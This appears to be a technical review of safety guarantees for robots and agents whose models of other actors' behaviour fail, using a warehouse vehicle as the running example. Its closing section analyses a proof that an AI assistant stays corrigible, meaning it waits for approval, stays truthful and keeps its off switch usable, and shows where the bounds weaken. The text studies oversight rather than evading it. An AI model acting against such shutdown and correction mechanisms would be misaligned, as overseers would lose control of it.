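The operator can use the frontier to see where extra effort would help most. At an outside share of 0.8 percent, the sensor that limits h to 0.1 raises the acceptable factor from 2.0 to 9.3, so the operator needs much less precise knowledge of the modelled workers' behaviour.

If the operator has estimated δ from a sample, the frontier is uncertain too. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) shows how to draw a cautious lower bound on it. In about 95 percent of samples, the conclusion holds for every combination below this line. Only a lower bound is needed because the aim is to identify assumptions under which the conclusion is safe.

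Combining the two limits also keeps the worst few cases from determining Λ. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) points out that a limit on the largest hidden bias can be too pessimistic when only a few cases are extreme, and instead limits the bias of a chosen proportion of cases. The operator can similarly count the most unusual 0.5 percent of encounters as outsiders and apply a factor of 5 to the rest.

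### Whether the parameter only moves the guess

A sceptic may say that Λ solves nothing, because the designer has only replaced the guess that workers behave as modelled with the guess that they differ from the model by at most a factor of 3. Both guesses are about behaviour that nobody has observed, and the second may look more scientific than it is.

The objection is right about certificates that state only a value of Λ and the resulting bound. It is weaker when the certificate reports the breakdown value, because calculating that value doesn't require guessing how workers really behave. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) describes this kind of analysis as a statement about how large a hypothetical bias would have to be to change a study's conclusions. The claim "The risk stays acceptable unless contacts are more than ten times as likely as modelled" is true whether or not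 anybody knows the real factor. People who know the site can then argue about whether a factor of 10 is plausible, and finding a group of workers with a higher factor would settle the matter.

Somebody still has to make that judgement, and it can be wrong even when the breakdown value is high. Some medical studies, for example, have turned out to contain extremely large hidden biases. The judgement is much harder when the limit applies at every step, because hardly anyone can say whether real workers' action probabilities stay within 2.3 percent of the model's. In that case the breakdown value is mainly useful as a warning that the certificate is fragile.

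Experience with ordinary workers is no guide to a partner who looks for weak points, because a partner who can repeat a one-in-a-million accident at will makes it a million times more likely.

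## Prediction regions, and partners who react to the agent

So far, each bound has depended on how wrong the certificate's model of worker behaviour is. *Conformal prediction* does not need a correct model. The designer records how far real workers stray from their predicted paths, and the vehicle then keeps at least that far from the predicted paths. Poor predictions only make it keep a greater distance. But the method requires future encounters to resemble the recorded ones, and they may not once the vehicle changes its behaviour.

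### From recorded errors to a safety distance

Suppose the designer records 99 encounters. At the start of each, a program predicts the worker's path. The encounter's *score* is the largest distance between the worker's predicted and actual positions at any step. The designer uses the 90th smallest score, say 1 metre, as the radius of a tube around every new predicted path.

If the next encounter is like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of old and new scores. With probability 90 percent it is one of the lowest 90, and the worker stays inside the tube. For N recorded encounters and an accepted *miss rate* α, the radius is score number

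k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. This works for any distribution of scores. The vehicle then plans a route that stays clear of the whole tube, with some extra room for the bodies of vehicle and worker. A contact requires the worker to leave the tube, so α is an upper bound on the risk, like δ in the earlier certificate. The argument assumes that such a route exists. In a narrow aisle there may be none.

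Since the score is the largest error in the whole encounter, longer encounters increase the radius rather than the bound on the risk. The bound based on per-step distance grew with the number of steps.

A low miss rate requires many recordings. For α = 0.001 the designer needs at least 999 encounters, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest error among them. The miss rate is then guaranteed only on average over the samples the designer might have drawn. To be 95 percent confident in the radius from one particular sample, the designer needs about 3,000 encounters, as many as it takes to confirm the same risk by counting contacts. Unlike counting, recording lets the vehicle keep a generous distance from workers. However, the recordings then show only how workers behave near a vehicle that keeps its distance, which may differ from how they behave when it comes closer.

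### When the vehicle comes closer

The ranking argument requires the encounters to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent encounters with the same mix of workers and the same vehicle policy are exchangeable, but encounters from before and after a policy change may not be, because workers may react to the new policy. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call such a change in behaviour an endogenous distribution shift, because the agent's own controller causes it.

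Suppose the vehicle uses a radius of 2 metres. The designer finds that 90 percent of workers stay within 1 metre of their predicted paths, so the operator reduces the radius to 1 metre. The vehicle now passes closer to workers, and they dodge more. If every metre taken off the radius adds half a metre to the distance that covers 90 percent of workers, that distance is now 1.5 metres and the new radius is too small.

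The operator can recalibrate repeatedly, and would choose a radius of 1.5 metres, then 1.25, then about 1.38. The values approach 1.33, where the radius equals the distance it needs to cover. Along the way, every second radius is too small.

### A margin for the reaction

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) derive a radius that is large enough after every update. In each round, called an episode, the agent follows one plan many times, records its partners, calibrates on the recordings and computes a new radius and plan.

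Their guarantee needs a limit on the partners' reaction:

largest change in the partner's path ≤ β × largest change in the agent's plan.

The two encounters being compared have the same partner and the same chance events, and differ only in the agent's plan. A second limit, L, is the most the plan can change for each metre of change in the radius. A one-metre change in the radius can therefore move the partner by at most κ = βL metres.

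Let r be the current radius and q the distance that covers the required share of partners under the current plan. If the agent changes to a radius r′, errors can grow by at most κ|r′ − r|. The new radius therefore has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

In the warehouse example r = 2, q = 1 and κ = 0.5, which gives r′ = (1 + 1)/1.5 = 1.33 metres. The radius shrinks by 0.67 metres, so errors can grow by at most 0.33 metres, from 1 to 1.33. Repeated calibration approached this same value, but here the vehicle reaches it in one step and never uses a radius that is too small. If the workers did not react at all, q would stay at 1 and the next two radii would be 1.11 and 1.04 metres.

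When the radius has to increase, it must increase by more than the measured errors alone would require, because partners may react to the agent's new plan. If q were 2.5 metres, the radius would have to grow from 2 metres to 3, twice the increase that the errors alone would require. If κ is 1 or more, an extra metre of radius may add a metre or more to the errors, so no radius is certain to be enough. The method also has to start from a radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the agent might follow.

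### A simulated pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walks in a straight line but, when the car comes near, moves away from it at up to twice the normal walking speed. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the program that predicts the pedestrian's path. They aimed for 90 percent coverage and used 1,000 runs per episode. To be 95 percent confident in each calibration, they used roughly the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st.

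With the correction for reactions, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 in the simulation's units, and the pedestrian stayed inside the tube at the target rate. Two other rules used fixed calibration data, one from the first episode and the other from a pedestrian who did not react. Both ended with a radius of about 0.54, and almost every pedestrian left the tube. A third rule recalibrated in each episode but left out the correction. Its coverage also fell to nearly zero in the early episodes, then recovered once the radius stopped changing.

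Coverage probably fell so much because the simulation contains little randomness. Most runs have similar errors, so a radius slightly too small misses nearly all of them. With more varied pedestrians, the same shortfall would reduce coverage less.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measured safety separately from coverage, as the share of runs in which the car and the pedestrian stayed at least 0.8 apart. The simulated reaction always pushes the pedestrian away from the car, so a pedestrian can leave the tube by successfully dodging the car. The collapse in coverage therefore means that the uncorrected rules had lost their guarantee, not that nearly every run ended in a collision. With the correction, both coverage and safety met the target.

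### Simulated drones that avoid collisions

In the second test, one drone flew among five others. The radius started at 8 metres. The first calibration gave a distance of about 1.31 metres, and with κ = 0.6 the formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres for the next episode. By the fifth update the radius was about 1.02 metres. The drone made more progress towards its goal, while coverage stayed above 90 percent. The two rules with fixed calibration data kept a radius of 1.31 metres. The reaction helped here because the other drones became easier to predict as the radius shrank.

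All four rules avoided every collision, so the experiment can't show that the correction prevents them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions while training with drones that did the same, and they hardly changed their behaviour when the tested drone changed its radius. The test was also small for a safety claim. Each episode had 100 test runs, and 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 3 percent per run.

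Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' proof that the radius settles requires κ below 1/3, but the experiment used κ = 0.6. Safety in each episode does not depend on this condition. The limit comes from the formula for increasing the radius, where the proof allows the distance from the final value to be multiplied by up to 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 3 for κ = 0.6. While the radius is shrinking, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75. The radius started far too large in the experiment and shrank, which may be why it still settled.

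To calibrate for five drones, the researchers calculated a separate distance for each and used the largest. This guarantees that each drone stays inside its tube in at least 90 percent of runs. However, the drones could leave their tubes in different runs, so all five are guaranteed to stay inside together in only 50 percent of runs. The measured coverage was much better, but a certificate for an aisle with five workers should still use one score per encounter, the largest error of any worker.

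### Calibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit do not need a numerical limit on how partners react to the agent. Their agent starts with no margin for prediction errors, records its partners' behavior, and calibrates a new margin from the recordings. It then repeats the process with the new margin until the margin hardly changes. Each update moves the margin only 80 or 90 percent of the way to the newly calculated value, to damp swings.

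They prove that the process settles if a change in behaviour, after passing through the calibration and the agent's new plan, always produces a smaller change in behaviour. In the warehouse example, the new change is half as large as the original. If it were 1.2 times as large, the radius would swing more and more widely, from 1 metre to 2.2, 0.76 and then 2.49 metres. The guarantee holds only once the process has settled.

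The researchers simulated vehicles that cross each other's paths. Only one vehicle used prediction regions in the two-vehicle runs, while all three did in the three-vehicle runs. A run counted as successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

| Vehicles and method | Positions outside the region (%) | Runs with a collision (%) | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
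| Two, no regions | – | 43.0 | 57.0 |
| Two, one calibration | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.5 |
| Two, repeated calibration | 12.4 | 0.5 | 96.5 |
| Two, repeated calibration and retrained predictor | 4.1 | 1.5 | 97.0 |
| Three, no regions | – | 35.2 | 24.5 |
| Three, one calibration | 40.4 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| Three, repeated calibration | 11.0 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
| Three, repeated calibration and retrained predictor | 7.1 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

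The target was to miss at most 15 percent of positions with two vehicles and 10 percent with three. With two vehicles, the regions from a single calibration were much too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three, the regions were too small and missed 40.4 percent of positions, though only 2.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. An operator therefore cannot know in advance whether partners' reactions will make an old calibration too cautious or too risky.

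With three vehicles, repeated calibration came much closer to the target, but its 11.0 percent was still slightly too high. The regions appeared to settle after four rounds, but they began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that behaviour has settled. Retraining the predictor in each round gave the best results overall.

The starting point matters outside a simulator because the method collects its first data without prediction regions, and 43 percent of the two-vehicle runs without them ended in a collision. A warehouse operator would have to start with too much distance and then reduce it, as in the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

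That approach also works for teams of robots that all adjust their margins. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated ground robots and drones moving in formation around obstacles, with margins that allowed for errors in the robots' predicted acceleration. The correction kept coverage above the 90 percent target, whereas without it coverage fell below the target and more robots collided after the first update. When the correction accounted only for changes in each robot's own margin, coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth update. An operator with several certified vehicles in one warehouse should therefore treat an update to one vehicle as a change to all of them.

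### Changes that the agent does not cause

Workers may also behave differently because the aisles are crowded or the shift is ending. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) adapt the region to a quantity the agent can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for any value of it. While driving, the agent observes the current value, generates a few hundred errors for it and takes a high quantile of them. It then adds a margin because the artificial errors may differ from the real ones.

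The experiment used a simulated corridor with two other vehicles, and the observed quantity was their sideways speed. Rahaman and colleagues created ten environments with increasingly different behaviour, trained the model on five and tested it on all ten. With the extra margin, the agent reached the 90 percent target in every environment and almost never collided. When it followed its initial plan without looking again, it collided often with a fixed calibration and sometimes with artificial errors but no margin. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions, even where coverage was poor.

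Setting the margin requires an estimate of how much the real errors differ from the artificial ones. Rahaman and colleagues estimate this from a few real recordings, or from similar conditions if there are none. They acknowledge that nobody can determine the difference without some prior knowledge. Their method does not cover partners who react to the agent's plans, a case they leave to future work. In the warehouse, the method could increase the radius on a crowded December afternoon, but it would not account for how workers respond when the vehicle starts to pass closer to them.

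If the size of the change is known, a theorem gives the coverage that remains. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, asked a person to watch simulated drone flights and stop each one when it became unsafe. From N such moments they calculated a region of positions and speeds that should contain a share 1 − α of future unsafe moments. If the distribution of unsafe moments then changes by a total variation distance d, the region still contains at least

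1 − α − (N/(N + 1)) (2d − d²)

of them. With α = 0.1, d = 0.05 and a large N, coverage is at least about 80 percent. A simpler argument gives a better result here. If the new case is independent of the calibration data, the definition of total variation distance implies that coverage falls by at most d, to 85 percent.

For the warehouse, with α = 0.001 and a tolerated risk of 0.01, the theorem allows a distance of about 0.0045 and the simpler argument allows 0.009. The second figure is almost the same as the breakdown value for the outside share, because replacing 0.9 percent of the partners changes the distribution by at most 0.009. Only changes in the prediction errors count towards this distance.

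Feldman and colleagues checked the theorem by changing where the drone started. When all the calibration flights started on one side of a room, the system missed many more dangers as flights from the other side became common, and its miss rate came fairly close to the theorem's limit. When a quarter of the calibration data came from the rarer side, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5 percent. Even a modest number of recordings of an unusual group can protect a certificate against changes in how common that group is.

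The same study shows that an agent can invalidate its own calibration even when nothing around it reacts. A drone crashed in 52 percent of simulated flights among fixed pillars. The researchers calculated a region meant to contain 90 percent of future crash states and made the drone avoid it. The drone still crashed in 32 percent of flights, now mostly near the corners of the pillars, because its changed behavior led to new kinds of crash. The crash rate fell to 14 percent when the drone kept its original policy and steered back towards earlier safe flights only after a warning.

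### How strongly partners react

With the correction for reactions, the certificate assumes that a change in the vehicle's plan moves workers by no more than a stated amount, instead of assuming that they behave as modelled. This is a gain because κ is a single number that the operator can test by changing the vehicle's behaviour and measuring the response. The guarantee still fails if κ is too low.

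Engineers can sometimes calculate the limit for robots from their equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for a warehouse worker. Cherenson and Panagou calculated it for six simulated drones carrying a load together, using the drones' equations of motion and known limits on the disturbances. In their simulated comparisons, the measured reactions all stayed below the calculated limits.

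A limit calculated from general assumptions can also be too large to use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that theirs grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. Suppose a change in the vehicle's plan can move the worker by 1 millimetre at each step. After 100 steps, the total is 10 centimetres if these differences only add up, but 2.6 metres if existing differences can also grow by 5 percent per step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the reaction from data by trying several radii and taking the steepest change. This estimate may be wrong, which lowers the confidence in the guarantee.

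An operator who is unsure of κ can reduce the radius in smaller steps. After a reduction from r to r′, the guarantee holds as long as the true κ is at most

(r′ − q)/(r − r′).

In the example, if the operator reduces the radius from 2 to 1.33 metres, the guarantee fails as soon as κ exceeds the assumed 0.5. A reduction to 1.5 metres tolerates a κ of up to 1, and one to 1.8 metres tolerates up to 4. After each step the operator can calibrate again and see how much the errors have grown. With smaller reductions, however, the vehicle keeps an unnecessarily large distance for longer.

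Some workers will not fit any useful limit. If a worker stands still until the vehicle is 2 metres away and then jumps aside, the reaction changes abruptly at that distance, so no finite β works and encounters with such workers have to count towards the outside share. Physical limits on speed always apply but are usually too weak, because even at a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, two possible paths of the same worker in opposite directions can be 16 metres apart after five seconds.

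The limit also covers only reactions within an encounter. If workers gradually learn that the vehicle always brakes and start to respond differently to the same plan, the operator has to calibrate again even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

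## Rules that state what an agent still guarantees after an assumption fails

When a worker reacts more strongly than the assumed limit, the operator loses the prediction region's guarantee. The worker might then stray a few centimetres outside the region or walk straight into the vehicle. Designers can do better by working out in advance what the agent must still do, or how bad the result can be, once a partner exceeds a limit. Rules for following another car are a simple example.

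### Keeping enough distance from the car ahead

In 2017 the company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of formal rules for automated cars. One rule gives the smallest gap at which a car can always stop behind another:

gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2f).

The car behind drives at speed v. In the worst case it accelerates at rate a during its reaction time t and then brakes at rate b. The car ahead drives at speed u and brakes at a rate of at most f.

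Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 21 metres before it starts to brake and 60.5 metres while braking, or 81.5 metres in total. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it travels 25 metres before it stops, so the gap has to be at least 56.5 metres.

| Braking of the car ahead | Gap needed (m) | Impact speed if the gap is 56.5 m (m/s) |
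|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 | no impact |
| 8.1 m/s² | 56.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 | 6.3 |
| Stops at once | 81.5 | 14.1 |

The impact speeds follow from the same equations as Mobileye's rule, though they are not part of it. If the gap is x metres too short, the car behind hits the stationary car at √(2bx). Because of the square root, even a small error matters. If the car ahead brakes only 0.1 m/s² harder than assumed, the impact speed is 1.6 m/s. Unless the car ahead reverses, the impact speed cannot exceed 14.1 m/s.

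As a fallback, another of Mobileye's rules requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. The gap in the example is based on the car behind braking at only 4 m/s². If that car can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, it stops within 51.3 metres and avoids an impact even when the car ahead stops at once. On a wet road it may not be able to brake this hard, and a car close behind it may not be able to stop in time.

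### Which behaviour a designer has to expect

The rule works with any value of f, so somebody has to decide whether 8 m/s² is enough. In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published standard 2846 on assumptions about other road users. IEEE's slide presentation *Overview of P2846* (2022) says the standard contains a minimum set of assumptions, with bounds, about "reasonably foreseeable behaviors". The presentation contrasts this with assuming that others could jump sideways into the road at any moment. A car designed for that could hardly drive past people on a pavement. IEEE compares the task with that of human drivers, who learn from daily experience what to expect of others.

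The standard sets out which assumptions designers must consider in each scenario. A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes how to choose values for them, update those values as a scenario unfolds, and check them by analysing how the safety model then behaves. IEEE warns that following the companion document does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. IEEE approved an amendment to the standard in 2025.

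Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios. They defined the scenarios, identified which features of other road users' motion matter for safety, and expressed the assumptions as limits on that motion.

Such limits define a partner class by permitted actions, as the walking speed does in the machinery standard. Anyone who exceeds them belongs to the outside share. If a designer sets f so that one hard stop in 1,000 exceeds it, the outside share is 0.1 percent of hard stops, and the impact speeds in the table show how bad those cases can be. "Reasonably foreseeable" does not correspond to any probability, since a rare event, such as the car ahead hitting a stationary lorry, can still be foreseeable.

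### A distance that shrinks with the disturbance

Control engineers have a general method, called *input-to-state safety*, for limiting the damage from a broken assumption. It is meant to ensure that a small unmodelled disturbance causes at most a small breach of the safety limit.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle should stay at least 2 metres from a worker, and let h be the distance between them minus 2 metres. The controller limits the speed at which they approach each other to αh. With α = 1 per second, they may approach at 1 m/s when they are 3 metres apart, and not at all when they are 2 metres apart. As long as the worker moves as modelled, h never becomes negative.

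Now let the worker approach up to D metres per second faster than modelled. The rate of change of h then satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh − D,

and if h starts at zero or above, it follows that h ≥ −D/α at all times. When h reaches −D/α, the controller makes the vehicle back away at a speed of D relative to the modelled worker, which exactly cancels the disturbance. The guaranteed distance is therefore

2 − D/α metres.

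With α = 1, an unmodelled speed of 0.5 m/s reduces the guaranteed distance from 2 metres to 1.5, and a full walking speed of 1.6 m/s reduces it to 0.4. At 2 m/s the guaranteed distance is zero, so this is the breakdown value for contact. A designer who wants to keep the full 2 metres despite a disturbance of 0.5 m/s can program the vehicle to aim for 2.5 metres.

The operator needs to know how large disturbances can be, but not how often they occur. The vehicle must also be able to do what the formula requires. If it can stop but not reverse, a worker who keeps walking towards it, however slowly, will reach it. A larger α makes the breach smaller in theory, but the vehicle then approaches people faster and has to react more sharply, so delays in its sensors and brakes matter more.

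### Controllers that may stop trying

Many rules for software agents are either kept or broken, unlike distances, which shrink gradually. Engineers can give such rules to a *synthesis* program, which builds a controller that satisfies them. The specification usually has the assume–guarantee form A ⇒ G, so it lets the controller do anything once the partners have broken A, as in the flight control example. Bloem and colleagues add that the synthesis program may use this freedom, for example to make the controller's circuit smaller.

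Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, work through a small specification with two request signals and two grant signals. In a warehouse, the requests could come from two suppliers' robots that want to enter a one-lane aisle, and the certified agent could be the controller that admits them:

A: the robots never request entry in the same step.

G₁: if robot 1 requests entry, the controller admits it in the next step.

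G₂: if robot 2 requests entry, the controller admits it in the next step.

G₃: the controller never admits both robots in the same step.

The full specification is A ⇒ (G₁ and G₂ and G₃). If both robots request entry at once, the controller cannot satisfy all three guarantees. Bloem and colleagues compare three controllers that all meet the specification.

| Response to simultaneous requests | Broken guarantees per broken assumption |
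|---|---|
| May ignore robot 2 from then on, even when it asks alone | no limit |
| Admits neither robot | 2 |
| Admits one robot | 1 |

They call a controller *k-robust* if, at every point in a run,

broken guarantees ≤ k × broken assumptions + d,

where d is a constant that allows a fixed number of extra errors. A synthesis program can then search for the controller with the smallest k. This ties the damage to the number of violations without requiring any knowledge of how likely they are. If the operator does know how often they happen, the bound also applies to averages. With k = 1, d = 0 and an average of 0.005 simultaneous requests per encounter, the controller breaks at most 0.005 guarantees per encounter on average.

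But counting violations can hide how serious they are. A controller that responds to simultaneous requests by admitting both robots breaks only G₃, so it is also 1-robust, although the robots may collide. Bloem and colleagues let the user assign a weight to each violation, and mention that simultaneous grants might deserve a higher one. If breaking G₃ has a weight of 10, the controller that admits both robots has k = 10, while the one that admits a single robot still has k = 1.

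For the aisle there is an even better solution. The controller alone decides whom to admit, so it can always keep G₃. The designer can therefore take this guarantee out of the conditional:

G₃ and (A ⇒ (G₁ and G₂)).

When two robots make requests at the same time, a robot may now have to wait, but the rule never allows both to be admitted. The certificate against collisions no longer depends on how the robots make their requests, although it still assumes that they enter only when admitted. Designers should check which assumptions each safety guarantee needs, because some may need fewer than the specification as a whole.

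An assumption that something will eventually happen, such as a robot leaving the aisle, cannot be violated at any single moment, because the robot may still leave later. *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses two requirements. After a temporary violation of a rule about what must never happen, the controller must recover with as few errors as possible. If something that should eventually happen never does, the controller must still fulfil as many guarantees as possible.

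The survey by Bloem and colleagues also describes *k-resilience*, a stronger property than k-robustness. A k-resilient controller keeps all its guarantees as long as no more than k violations occur between sufficiently long periods without violations. This does not cover a partner who commits k + 1 violations in quick succession.

In the survey, Bloem and colleagues also criticise robust synthesis for optimising only against the worst possible partner. A flight control system may be unable to guarantee service to more than 100 planes if all of them declare an emergency at once. That is very unlikely, so the system should still try to serve them all. Bloem and colleagues therefore treat "Never Give Up!" as a separate goal from limiting the damage in the worst case. One method they describe warns a human operator in advance and hands over control when the environment starts to behave in a way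 that could make the guarantees impossible to keep.

### Correcting the assumption after a violation

A designer can also learn from a violation what the assumptions were missing. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) presents a system that lets a robot use this information while it works.

In their example, a robot has to go from an assembly area to a loading area without ever being in the same region as an obstacle. It can go through an aisle or a walkway. The obstacle is in the walkway and the user assumes it will stay there, so the robot has learned only the route through the aisle. Then the obstacle moves into the aisle.

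A monitor detects the broken assumption, and the program relaxes it to allow the move that just happened. The program then checks whether the robot can still guarantee its task. In this case it cannot, so the program creates a new skill, driving through the walkway, and builds a new strategy around it. If the program finds no suitable skill, it reports that the robot cannot recover. An earlier method would have prompted the user to add the assumption that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle, and the robot would have waited. Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated their system on a real robot in a factory-like setting.

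The robot in the example happened to still be in the assembly area when the obstacle moved. If it had already been in the aisle, the assumption and the safety rule would have failed at the same moment. Repair protects the agent in later steps and encounters, but the agent needs other protection, such as an emergency stop, for the first violation. The new assumption may also be only slightly better than the old one. It allows the obstacle to move from the walkway to the aisle but not back, so a person who turned round would break it.

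Relaxing an assumption can force the designer to give up guarantees. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, study how to give up as little as possible. In their example, a controller grants two devices access to a shared connection, which the designer wrongly assumed nobody would ever lock. The controller has to grant every request eventually, never grant access to both devices at once, and never grant access while the connection is locked.

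An earlier repair method dropped the assumption completely. To make the requirements achievable again, it also dropped the rule against granting access while the connection is locked, even though the rule was meant for exactly that situation. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a smaller change is enough. If the designer assumes only that the connection always eventually becomes available again, the controller can keep every guarantee by waiting.

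The program searches for many such repairs, checks whether a controller can fulfil each one, and ranks them by criteria such as how much of the original specification they preserve. In the case studies, it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees, and it did better than a simpler program that only deleted broken assumptions and the guarantees that had become impossible.

Keeping all the guarantees was easier in the example because the guarantees set no deadline for granting a request. The controller still grants every request eventually, but the wait can now be arbitrarily long. If the specification had required access within 100 steps, assuming that the lock will eventually open would not be enough. That assumption is also a guess, because finding the connection locked once does not show that it will open again, and no finite wait can prove that it won't. A certificate for an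 encounter with a fixed horizon should therefore replace "eventually" with a number of steps, which observers can check.

### Searching for the smallest change that causes a failure

Engineers can also look for a controller's weak points before deployment. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) define a controller's *tolerance* as the largest set of deviations under which it still meets its specification. Calculating this set is not feasible for a neural network in a complicated simulator, so they search for the smallest deviation that causes a failure, because small deviations are more likely to occur.

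One example is a simulated car whose specification is to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. The deviations are two numbers that change how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. An outer search proposes values for these numbers. For each proposal, an inner search looks for a run in which the car breaks the specification, guided by a score for how far the car stays within its limits. The outer search then uses the results to look for smaller deviations.

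The search looks for the breakdown value but can only approach it from above. By the formula, the car following at 60 metres in the earlier example can avoid an impact as long as the car ahead brakes at no more than 9.3 m/s². A search that tries only whole numbers would find a failure at 10 m/s² and report that as the smallest. If it tried nothing above 9, it would find no failure. As with the programs trained to beat KataGo, a search that finds no failure does not prove safety.

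When several quantities can change, which change counts as smallest also depends on the units. The car at 60 metres fails if the car ahead brakes about 1.3 m/s² harder than the assumed 8, or if its own reaction time increases by about 0.11 seconds. The change in reaction time looks more than ten times smaller in these units, but as percentages the changes are 16 percent for braking and 11 percent for reaction time. To know which failure is more likely, a designer needs data on how much each quantity varies.

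### When a wrong model still protects

A guarantee can hold in full even when an assumption fails. Suppose a designer calculated the 56.5-metre gap by assuming that the car ahead brakes at exactly 8 m/s² until it stops. A car that brakes gently, speeds up and brakes again violates this assumption. But if it never brakes harder than 8 m/s², it is always at least as far ahead as the modelled car, so the gap is still large enough.

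Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, state a general condition of this kind. Their agent does not know exactly how its environment works, so for each action it considers a set of possible next states. Normally the guarantee requires this set to include the state that actually follows. Yang and colleagues observe that a wrong set can also be enough:

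highest danger among the predicted next states ≥ danger of the real next state.

The danger of a state is zero if the agent can avoid ever breaking a safety limit, even in the worst case its model allows. Otherwise, the sooner a breach could occur, the higher the danger. The paper's sentence introducing the formula has this comparison backwards, but the formula is correct.

To see why this works, suppose the agent only takes actions for which every predicted next state has zero danger. By the condition, the real next state also has zero danger. From there the agent again has an action that leads only to states of zero danger, and so on. Its predictions don't have to include what actually happens, as long as they always include something at least as dangerous.

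Yang and colleagues write about environments, but their argument applies equally to partners. It matters how dangerous a partner's behaviour is, not how closely it resembles the model. For example, a cyclist is outside a class of walking workers, but one who rides away from the warehouse vehicle is less dangerous than a worker who steps in front of it. A cyclist who rides towards the vehicle may be more dangerous than any modelled worker.

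The condition is hard to verify because it must hold for the real partner in every situation the agent can reach. Still, it may be easier to argue that nobody does worse than the modelled worst case than to list everything people might do. Yang and colleagues mention the condition in their discussion but do not test it in their experiments. The experiments do show that pessimism can severely restrict exploration. In one, a moderate overestimate of how abruptly the system can change reduced the safe zone the agent could explore from 100 to about 1 percent of the maximum.

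### An assistant that always asks, and a human who always agrees

Some guarantees for AI systems depend on the person who supervises them. *Corrigibility* means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves such a guarantee of corrigibility for an assistant that can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off.

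The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh acting without permission or lying. If the assistant has learned these scores perfectly and plans perfectly, it always waits for permission and always tells the truth.

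Real systems learn imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

Pr(failure) ≤ Cε.

The assistant fails if it does not wait, if it lies, or if it does something with avoidable lasting effects. The error ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned objective. C is the sum of 1/Δ₁, 1/Δ₂ and 1/Δ₃, where the Δs are safety margins the designer sets through the weights. If each margin is 10, C is 0.3, and ε has to be below about 0.0033 to keep the probability of failure below 0.001.

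This bound does not require a careful human, because in a single round the assistant decides whether to wait and what to say before the human answers. But the error in the learned objective has to be small for every possible course of events, including those with unusual human responses. The paper's abstract refers to a mean-squared error, an average that can be small even if the error is large in a few rare cases. A designer who tested the assistant only with typical users would not know the largest error.

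The bound on failures also becomes much weaker over several rounds, because it contains the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds t, where γ is the discount factor. The proof requires γ to be well below one half unless the designer also clips the rewards. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the sum is over a billion, so ε would have to be smaller than about a billionth for the bound to be informative.

Nayebi also claims that the assistant is good for the human on balance. For a single round, the expected value of its task is at least −BCε, where B is the largest possible gain or loss. This requires two more assumptions. *Vigilance* means that the human switches the assistant off whenever the proposed action is worse than shutting down, given what the human knows. *Caution*, which describes the situation more than the human's character, means that shutting down immediately is not harmful on average.

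The next table shows what each assumption contributes when the assistant behaves perfectly but its proposed action is worth −2. The last row is Nayebi's example.

| Value of shutting down | Human | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches off bad proposals | 0 |
| 0 | Always approves | −2 |
| −1 | Switches off bad proposals | −1 |
| −1 | Always approves | −2 |

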